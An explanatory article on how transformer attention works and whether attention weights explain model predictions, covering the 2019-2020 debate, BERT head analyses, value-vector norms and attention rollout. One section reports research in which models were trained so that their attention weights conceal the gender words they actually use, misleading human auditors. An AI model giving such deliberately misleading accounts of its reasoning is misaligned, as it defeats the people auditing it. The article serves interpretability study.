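# Reading attention patterns in transformers as variable binding or as explanation

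## What an attention pattern is

The transformer is the standard neural network architecture for building large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). It produces text one piece at a time. Before each new piece, it repeatedly computes weights between 0 and 1 on the earlier pieces and uses them to take averages. These are called attention weights, and an attention pattern is the full table of them that one component of the network produces on one input.

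Patterns are easy to display as a grid of shaded squares or as lines between words, and people have hoped to learn from them since the design first appeared. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) suggested in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, that attention might have the side benefit of making models more interpretable. Many of the patterns they looked at seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentences.

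Some readers of such pictures treat a large weight as an explanation of the output, saying that the model wrote this word because it attended to that one. Others treat it as a trace of variable binding, a temporary link between a role and its value in this input, such as "Ann's city" and "Rome". Either interpretation may be right in a particular case, but the weight itself is only a number in an average, so this section explains the arithmetic first.

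### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A long word often becomes several tokens: in the Anthropic model that Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined, "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability". The running example here uses short words, and each word and each full stop counts as one token:

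> Ann lives in Rome. Bob lives in Oslo. Ann lives in

That makes thirteen tokens, and the model has to supply the fourteenth. A competent model supplies "Rome".

The model first turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token; large models use thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), each of which reads it and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and each token position has its own. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and carries each layer's output to later layers.

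A layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each position separately, and the attention part moves information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). So for the final "in" to yield "Rome", some attention component has to bring information about Rome to that position. A few layers up, the vector at the position of "Rome" no longer describes just the word "Rome", because earlier layers may have added almost anything to it.

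After the last layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities.

### The attention formula

The attention part of a layer has several heads, which run in parallel. Each head has its own four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, whose entries were set during training. The residual stream at position $i$ is a row of numbers, written $x_i$. The final "in" is at position $i = 13$.

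The head multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i = x_i W_Q$. It multiplies the vector at every position $j$ by $W_K$ to get a key, $k_j = x_j W_K$, and by $W_V$ to get a value, $v_j = x_j W_V$. A common metaphor for these multiplications is that the query encodes what a position is looking for, the key what a position has to offer, and the value what it hands over.

The head then scores each pair of positions by the dot product of query and key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way:

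$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Dot products are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because longer vectors tend to give dot products of larger magnitude. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. In the original transformer $d_k$ was 64, so the divisor was 8. If the final "in" has a dot product of 24 with "Rome" and 8 with "Oslo", the scores after division are 3 and 1.

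The head then applies a causal mask. A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so the head sets $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ wherever $j$ comes after $i$. The mask doesn't affect the final "in", since nothing follows it, but it prevents the position of "Rome" from attending to "Oslo".

Last, the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

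With $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, "Rome" gets $20.1 / 22.8 \approx 0.88$ and "Oslo" gets $2.7 / 22.8 \approx 0.12$. Without the division by 8, the scores would have been 24 and 8, and "Oslo" would have received about one ten-millionth of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores make the softmax's gradients extremely small, leaving almost no signal for training.

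The sum runs over every visible token, so the figures 0.88 and 0.12 are correct only if the other eleven tokens score far lower, around −5. If those eleven all scored 0, the weight on "Rome" would drop to 0.59 even though its own score stayed the same. Adding the same constant to all thirteen scores would change none of the weights. A weight therefore measures only how well a token matches relative to the other visible tokens on this input.

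The head now averages the values by these weights, multiplies the result by $W_O$ and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. Vaswani and colleagues stacked the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, which reduces the scoring and averaging to two matrix products:

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\big(Q K^{\top} / \sqrt{d_k}\big), \qquad \text{averaged values} = A\,V$$

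The matrix $A$ is the attention pattern. For the running example, it is a 13-by-13 table with zeros above the diagonal, and the 0.88 is one cell in its last row. Saying that one position "attends to" another means only that the cell for that pair is large.

### Where a head reads and what it moves

Elhage and colleagues regrouped the matrices so that a head falls into two pieces. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with $X_{\le i}$ for the residual-stream vectors up to position $i$ and $o_i$ for what the head writes there:

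$$a_i = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i \, W_Q W_K^{\top} \, X_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j \, W_V W_O$$

The query-key circuit, $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, determines where the head attends, and the output-value circuit, $W_V W_O$, determines what it copies from the attended position into its output.

$W_V$ and $W_O$ do not occur in the first equation, so changing their values leaves this head's pattern on this input the same, with 0.88 on "Rome", but can change the head's effect. If the output-value circuit turns whatever it finds at a city into 2 points on that city's own logit, the head adds 1.76 to "Rome" and 0.24 to "Oslo". Flipping the sign of $W_O$ makes the head subtract those amounts, which pushes the answer towards "Oslo". If the circuit instead passes on only the fact that the attended word is a city, worth 2 points to every city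 name, the head favours neither.

The copying version is the natural guess, and often a good one. In a one-layer transformer with no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying, by their summary measure. They also identified a drawback of splitting the work between two circuits. If a head raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Once the weight on "keep" is fixed, what the head writes depends only on "keep", so its effect on "mind" and "bay" is the same whether the current word is "in" or "at".

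"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to separate where heads attend from what they move. The model is run once to record every head's attention pattern, then run again with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLPs, and leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the second run is linear because the first has already determined where each head attends. Each logit is then the sum of a fixed contribution from each token.

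*Legible-by-Construction (2026)* calls the pattern the legible half of a head and the output-value circuit the opaque half. The second label is fair, but the first may overstate how much a pattern reveals. A pattern shows only the query-key circuit's output, a single number per pair of positions, and many different matches can give the same number. In the example, "Rome" scores 3 and "Oslo" scores 1. Both could get 1 point for being a city, with "Rome" getting 2 more either for belonging to Ann or for being the first city in the text. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* addresses the lack of tools for finding out why a model attends to a particular token, and tries to break scores into interpretable parts like these.

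### Intervening on a head

An attention pattern does not show what a head writes or what later layers do with it, so researchers change the model's internals and observe the effect on the output. Studies commonly use two kinds of change and one measurement.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, to see what changes. In the running example, one would ablate the head's output at the final "in" and check whether the model still gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Oslo".

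An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces part of the model's internal state on one input with the same part from another input. For example, one could run the model on "Ann lives in Oslo. Bob lives in Rome. Ann lives in", save the head's output at the last position, insert it into the run on the original text, and see whether the answer moves towards "Oslo".

The logit difference is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a specific wrong answer, using the scores before they are converted to probabilities. If "Rome" scores 9 and "Oslo" scores 5, the difference is 4. An ablation that reduces it to 1 has a large effect, even though "Rome" still scores higher.

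Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer the interchange to the ablation. Ablating a head disturbs everything its output contributes to, including the information that the text is English and that a place name is due. The swapped prompt keeps all that constant and changes only who lives where. They favour the logit difference for a similar reason, because the effect of a component that raises every city name equally cancels out. But the difference can also grow because the wrong answer's score fell, so they advise checking the two scores separately.

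### What a weight of 0.88 might show

A weight of 0.88 on "Rome" does not establish that "Rome" was the word that mattered most, that the model answered "Rome" because this head attended to it, or that the model has bound Ann to Rome.

The token with the largest attention weight did not necessarily matter most. Each weight multiplies a vector, so if "Rome" has a weight of 0.88 and "Oslo" 0.12, "Oslo" still contributes the larger vector if its original vector is ten times as long. Other heads, with their own patterns, also write to the same position. And the column labelled "Rome" stands for a position, whose residual stream may by then hold information from elsewhere in the text. Luger and colleagues found an example of this in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87.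 They traced this in part to an earlier head, which had attended from "a" back to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambia-related information at the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries it mostly stayed well above that, at a median of 0.27. The word "a" itself seems to have had little to do with the high weight, but this could not be inferred from the pattern alone.

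The claim that the model answered "Rome" because of this head is an explanation, and it is faithful only if it describes what the model computed. "Rome" could matter a great deal but reach the output through another head, while later layers don't use what this one writes. The head could even make the answer less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda mention studies that found heads which consistently lowered performance on the task. Ablating the head helps test the claim, but the head may have contributed even if the answer survives, because some models contain backup heads that take over when a main head fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this compensation restored about 0.7 of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that had supplied 3 points of logit difference would lower the total by only 0.9.

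A claim of variable binding needs still more evidence, because it concerns what the head would do on other inputs. In the running example, at least three rules would put the attention weight on "Rome": attend to the city of the person just named, attend to the first city in the text, or attend to whatever followed the same words last time. Prompts on which these rules would put the weight on different words can distinguish between them.

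| Rule | Original prompt | Same text, but ending "Bob lives in" | "Oslo is where Bob lives. Rome is where Ann lives. Ann lives in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of the person just named | Rome | Oslo | Rome |
| First city in the text | Rome | Rome | Oslo |
| Whatever followed the same words | Rome | Oslo | neither city |

Only the first rule looks like binding, and even a head that passed all of these prompts would have shown only where it attends, not that the model uses the link to fetch the answer. A large weight also doesn't have to mean that two things belong together. The head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" preferred mismatches. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

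## What it takes for attention weights to explain a prediction

Someone who says that the weight of 0.88 explains why the model answered "Rome" could mean that "Rome" influenced the answer more than any other token did, which ranks the inputs by importance. They could also mean that a reader who sees "Rome" highlighted will find the answer reasonable, which treats the highlight as a rationale. Or they could mean that the head copied the city from the position of "Rome" and so raised that city's logit, which describes the computation.

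In 2019 and 2020, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain predictions, and much of the disagreement came from conflating these meanings. Most of the models studied were recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so the measurements don't transfer directly to today's transformers, though several of the arguments do.

### Faithful, plausible and exclusive

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A rationale only has to be plausible, but an account of the computation has to be faithful, and so does a ranking of inputs used to predict what the model would do without a particular word.

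Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights wouldn't show which words the model had used. They therefore reject both user performance and human ratings as evidence of faithfulness. A person who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They think the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, such as one that convinces a judge who is considering a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend.

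A prediction can also have more than one faithful explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a question "Sports", and any one of three sentences in it would have been enough for that label. Pointing to any of the three gives a true explanation. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, suggest that this kind of repetition is partly why deleting the most heavily weighted sentence often leaves a classification unchanged.

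### The argument that attention is not explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the dispute. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word mattered, and substituting different weights should change the prediction. Neither held consistently in their experiments, so they concluded that standard attention modules do not provide meaningful explanations.

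Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word, which also depends on the surrounding words. One attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$ and averages the vectors, and a classifier with parameters $\theta$ turns the average into a prediction. For a yes-or-no task:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

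Here $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. The model has one set of attention weights per text and no further attention layers, so each weight affects the output much more directly than it would in a transformer. Jain and Wallace used ten datasets, including movie reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries, questions about CNN stories, and sentence pairs where the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other.

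To test the first premise, they compared attention with two other rankings of the words. One ranks words by gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each word's input. The other, leave-one-out, ranks them by how far the prediction moves when each word is deleted. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

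On the IMDb movie reviews, attention and gradients had a mean $\tau$ of 0.37, which means that they ranked about 69 of every 100 word pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50. For attention and leave-one-out, the mean was about 0.30. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. But when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on IMDb and 0.81 on a task about types of anaemia. They suspected that the BiLSTM caused the low correlations, because it mixes information from all the words before the attention layer assigns its weights, but the heat map displays those weights over the original words.

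Low agreement with gradients counts against attention only if gradients measure importance well. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients as ground truth, but they note that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. Later work weakened this defence. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that Neely and colleagues (2021) found little correlation across a range of importance measures and argued that agreement between them is the wrong test.

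The second premise doesn't depend on another measure. Jain and Wallace kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed, shuffled the attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative movie review, the attention layer put much of its weight on "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

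They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost as it was. With $\hat{\alpha}$ for the original weights and $\tilde{\alpha}$ for the substitute, the search for a single substitute is:

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \hat{\alpha}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\hat{\alpha})\big) \le \epsilon$$

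The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words. The total variation distance (TVD) measures how much the prediction changes. Jain and Wallace allowed a change of up to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, and for many texts they found alternative weights with a divergence near the maximum. In the movie review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and the model's output was still 0.01.

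The formula for $\hat{y}$ suggests how this can happen. If the BiLSTM has spread the evidence of a bad review over the whole text, so that $\theta \cdot h_t$ is about −4.6 at every word, then every set of attention weights gives a prediction of 0.01. The exceptions in the experiments are consistent with this. Changing the weights did change the prediction when a few words in a discharge summary revealed that a patient had diabetes.

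### Deleting the largest weights

Serrano and Smith set a weaker requirement. They tested only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance to the prediction, not whether those vectors still correspond to the original words. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes. Some were hierarchical attention networks, which attend to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences.

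They set the largest weight in the final attention layer to zero, scaled up the others so that they again summed to 1, and reran the classifier. The rescaling kept the average vector from shrinking to a size that never occurred in training. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. Yet in the recurrent hierarchical models, removing the largest weight changed the predicted class for only about 9 to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, even though these models usually attended to ten sentences or fewer.

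Next they removed items one at a time, starting with the largest attention weight, until the predicted class changed. They compared this with an order based on gradients, which measure how strongly the decision responded to each attention weight. In all 16 of their models with an encoder, the gradient order changed the class with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. This is better evidence against attention than the correlations, because it counts how many removals each order needs and doesn't assume that gradients are right.

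Without an encoder to mix the words, attention ranked them by importance about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention weights predict importance only noisily and should not be used to justify a decision. They noted that they had defined importance by the winning class alone, so a large weight might still have marked something that pushed towards another class.

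### What the objections reach

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing and did not dispute Jain and Wallace's first premise. They made two objections to the experiments on the second premise, that different weights should give different predictions.

One objection is that the network learned to compute its attention weights together with everything else, whereas Jain and Wallace chose substitutes separately for each text, and no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that such weights can't count as a rival explanation of equal standing. This seems right, but the shuffling result still stands. If shuffling the weights barely changes the output, then the prediction didn't depend much on where the model attended, even if the network would never have produced the shuffled weights.

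Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. The average IMDb review has 179 words, so the model combines 179 weights into one number, and many sets of weights will give the same result. They consider this objection decisive if an explanation is a plausible rationale, but if it is an account of how inputs lead to outputs, they accept that Jain and Wallace's demand for exclusivity makes sense.

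They proposed four tests of their own, using BiLSTMs and six of the same datasets.

1. They fixed all the weights to be equal, to see whether the model needed attention at all. On AG News, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they wrote, and dropped both news datasets.
2. They retrained each model from eight random starting points to find out how much the weights vary anyway. On short movie-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights hardly changed. For patients without diabetes they changed a great deal, which makes the large shifts that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising. It also makes those weights a poor basis for explaining anything.
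3. They took the BiLSTM's attention weights and imposed them on a much simpler network, an MLP that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out useful words, the MLP should improve.
4. They trained a second BiLSTM, the adversary, to match the first one's predictions on a whole dataset while attending as differently as possible. Its training loss was $\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$, where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ the original model, KL another measure of difference between weights, and $\lambda$ the value placed on that difference.

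The table gives F1 scores for the four datasets they kept.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, its own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| MLP, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| MLP, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| MLP, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
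| MLP, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the MLP did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are far from arbitrary. But the test measures how useful they are to a different model. The adversary that supplied the IMDb weights was as accurate as the original, with an F1 of 0.905. The MLP that used the adversary's weights scored only 0.700, worse than with equal weights. A BiLSTM can therefore classify reviews well with attention weights that would badly mislead anyone who used them to judge each word separately.

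Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries on all four datasets that kept their accuracy with an average divergence of 0.4 or more. The weights were harder to change than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested, but Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that anyone seeking a single faithful interpretation in attention should be cautious because such adversaries exist.

Jacovi and Goldberg traced the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace relied on the assumption that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs must reason similarly. The adversary test relies more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Both assumptions are open to doubt, especially the second, since two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps. If the original and the adversary compute their answers differently, different weights could be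 faithful to each. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation method to have counterexamples, and proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of whether it is faithful everywhere.

### Weights that mislead people

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary often put nearly all its attention on one uninformative word, which people would hardly find convincing. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models whose weights look sensible while hiding words that the models depend on. They listed the words to hide, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty to the training loss:

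$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_t\Big)$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is the set of listed words. The penalty is zero when these words get no attention and grows without limit as their combined share of attention approaches 100%.

One task was to identify a person's gender from a biography, with labels taken from the pronouns. BERT, an early transformer, reached 72.8% accuracy without the pronouns and 100% with them. Pruthi and colleagues examined the attention from the special position that BERT uses for classification. Before the penalty, the head that attended most to the pronouns gave them 99.7% of its weight. Afterwards, no head gave them more than 0.001%, but accuracy was still 99.9%, which the model could not have reached without the pronouns.

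The BiLSTMs did this by moving information between words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention weights on the pronouns to exactly zero, the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of biographies correctly, because the vectors for neighbouring words already contained the information it needed. Accuracy fell to about 50% in a model without this mixing.

They also showed three graduate students biographies with words highlighted according to attention weights. The weights came from BiLSTMs that used gender to predict whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights, but none when they saw the manipulated ones. They still rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the originals. The sample was small,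 but the students agreed almost perfectly.

An auditor can't conclude from a model's attention weights that it ignores gender, at least without knowing how its developers trained it. This doesn't imply that ordinary training hides anything.

### What carries over to transformers

The distinction between an explanation and the only explanation is a point of logic, so it applies to any model. Jain and Wallace's worry about mixing also applies to transformers, as the word "a" in the Zambia passage illustrates. The BERT experiment is direct evidence that a transformer can use words that receive almost no visible attention.

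The correlation values don't carry over to transformers, because they depended heavily on the encoder even in 2019. Shuffling the weights would also be a different experiment, because the BiLSTM has only one attention pattern to change, whereas changing one early head in a transformer alters the queries and keys of later layers, and backup heads may keep the output the same. A language model also chooses among thousands of tokens, so matching its full output is harder than matching a single probability, and almost any disturbance might change its top choice. Serrano and Smith warned for this reason that their count of changed decisions would be too coarse for language modelling.

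*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the earlier studies mostly concerned classifiers and measured sensitivity. It redistributes 16 to 24% of the attention in models including GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2, and tests whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. This is a stricter test than checking whether the output changes at all.

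*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports a clear mismatch between attention weights and influence on the prediction, in a transformer for a number theory problem whose input positions correspond to whole numbers. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention, but activation patching had the largest effect at position 31, and position 11 was not among the ten most influential. The head listed for comparison gave position 31 a weight below 0.01. The attention patterns correctly suggested that prime-numbered positions matter but were wrong about which primes.

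Recent assessments mostly give the weights a limited role. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes raw attention as unreliable for causal explanation but notes that people still use it widely for debugging. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) treat attention patterns as a source of hypotheses that researchers must then test by intervening on the heads. Another approach combines the weights with gradients. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient where the gradient is positive. Serrano and Smith had already found that deleting weights in order of the product of weight and gradient often changed a model's decision with fewer deletions than ordering them by attention alone.

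Some applied papers still use the weights themselves as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case. The model has three attention heads for each law, and it explains a prediction by giving the sentence that each head weights most. For the Indian law on cruelty by a husband or his relatives, it picked out a sentence saying that a man had harassed his wife over her dowry. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and side with Wiegreffe and Pinter.

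Pawar and colleagues' model avoids one of the main problems by encoding every sentence separately and then averaging the results. A weight on a sentence therefore does concern that sentence, much as in the simple encoder for which Jain and Wallace found good agreement with gradients. Pawar and colleagues also test the faithfulness of the explanations by deleting the top sentences and checking whether the prediction changes. They further suggest that lawyers can discard a predicted law when its explanation makes no sense. That could catch errors even if the explanations were unfaithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system.

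## Why a token's weight is not its contribution

A token can receive a large attention weight and still add almost nothing to the output. *What Does BERT Look At?* reports this, and it also provides the best observational case for reading a transformer's attention weights. In some of BERT's heads, direct objects attend to their verbs and words like "the" attend to their nouns, although nobody trained BERT on grammatical labels.

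### Heads that match grammatical relations

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested how well each of BERT's 144 attention heads predicts grammatical relations between words. They ran the model on newspaper sentences that linguists had annotated with these relations. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction, ignoring the special tokens that BERT adds to its input. The baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, with the best distance chosen for each relation.

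| Relation (attending word → attended word) | Best head, % correct | Fixed distance, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner → noun ("the" → "cat") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object → verb ("letter" → "wrote") | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary → verb ("was" → "seen") | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition → its object ("in" → "Rome") | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject → verb ("Ann" → "lives") | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifier → noun ("stock" → "market") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
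| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The head for noun modifiers scored 70.4%, barely above the 70.2% baseline of always picking the next word. The direct-object head is harder to match with such a rule, because verbs and their objects can be several words apart. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing, picking a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word.

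A match like this is evidence that the head's query-key circuit computes something that mostly coincides with the relation. Clark and colleagues picked the best of 144 heads for each relation, which inflates the scores slightly, but luck in that selection is very unlikely to produce a 47-point lead. The match doesn't show what the head writes when it attends to the verb, or whether BERT uses that output to predict anything.

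Their other main finding, about the separator token BERT puts after each stretch of text, is a reason to take that gap seriously. In layers 6 to 10, separators received more than half of all attention, when an even spread would have given them about 1/64. Yet from layer 5 onwards, the gradients for these weights were very small, so attending more or less to separators would barely have changed BERT's output. In the direct-object head, words that weren't nouns mostly attended to a separator. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to separators as a "no-op" when its function doesn't apply.

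### The length of the vector behind the weight

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained how a head can attend to a token but add almost nothing from that token to its output. Each weight $a_{ij}$ multiplies a transformed vector, which is $f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O$ apart from a bias term. They therefore measure the length, or norm, of the product, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = a_{ij} \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$. Suppose the final "in" of the running example gives "Rome" a weight of 0.88 and "Oslo" 0.12, but the transformed vector has length 0.1 for "Rome" and 2 for "Oslo". "Rome" then adds a vector of length $0.88 \times 0.1 \approx 0.09$, and "Oslo" adds one of length $0.12 \times 2 = 0.24$. "Oslo" contributes almost three times as much as "Rome", even though a heatmap of the weights would show "Rome" as dominant.

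In BERT, the separators behaved like "Rome" in this example. They received large weights, but their vectors were so short that they generally contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, so the more attention a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be. This supports the no-op interpretation much better than the weights alone could.

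For ordinary words the correction is smaller. Their weights and vector lengths were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), and across heads the lengths typically varied by about 22% around the average. Rare words had longer vectors than common ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), while the weights hardly depended on frequency. BERT thus reduces the contribution of words like "of" through the output-value circuit, which an attention pattern doesn't show. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues also recovered more accurate word-to-word matches from the norms than from the weights.

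However, the norm measures only how much a token adds to the residual stream, not the direction of what it adds. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel in the sum, yet each gets a high score. A long vector might also raise every city's logit equally, without changing their ranking.

### What a position holds by the later layers

Even a perfect measure of what a head takes from the position of "Rome" would not show how much of it came from the word "Rome". In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated this for BERT with gradients. For each position and layer, they measured how strongly the vector there responds to a small change in each input token, then divided by the total over all tokens. After one layer, a token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector at its own position. The median fell to 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% after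 the last layer. In the last two layers, 30% of positions responded more strongly to some other token than to their own.

The labels on a heatmap still have some meaning. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map that recovered the original token from its last-layer vector 93% of the time. The vector at "Rome" usually still identifies the word "Rome", but most of what influences it comes from other tokens.

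Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input. Both start from each layer's attention pattern, averaged over heads, and mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$, because the residual stream also carries every position's own vector forward:

$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{W}_l + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I$$

Attention rollout then multiplies these matrices from the first layer upwards, $\tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}$. Suppose that in layer 2 the final "in" gives an attention weight of 0.88 to the position of "Rome", and that in layer 1 this position gives 0.6 to "Ann" and 0.4 to itself. Halving the weights and adding the residual part gives 0.44 for the step from "in" to "Rome", 0.30 for "Rome" to "Ann", and 0.70 for "Rome" to itself. Through this position, rollout assigns $0.44 \times 0.70 \approx 0.31$ to the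 word "Rome" and $0.44 \times 0.30 \approx 0.13$ to "Ann". It adds up such products over all paths.

Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token to the final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so here the path from "Rome" carries 0.44 and the path from "Ann" carries 0.30. Flow therefore spreads importance over more tokens than rollout does.

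Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". They compared each method's ranking of the words with a ranking from gradients and with one based on how much the prediction changed when they replaced each word with an unknown-word token. They repeated the gradient comparison for sentiment classification with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table gives mean rank correlations for the last layer.

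| Compared with | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words, verb model | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients, verb model | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gradients, DistilBERT | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

This is a real improvement for the small verb model, especially on the test that changes the input. Raw weights from the first layer did nearly as well, at 0.69, which fits the idea that mixing is the problem. On DistilBERT, no method agreed much with the gradients.

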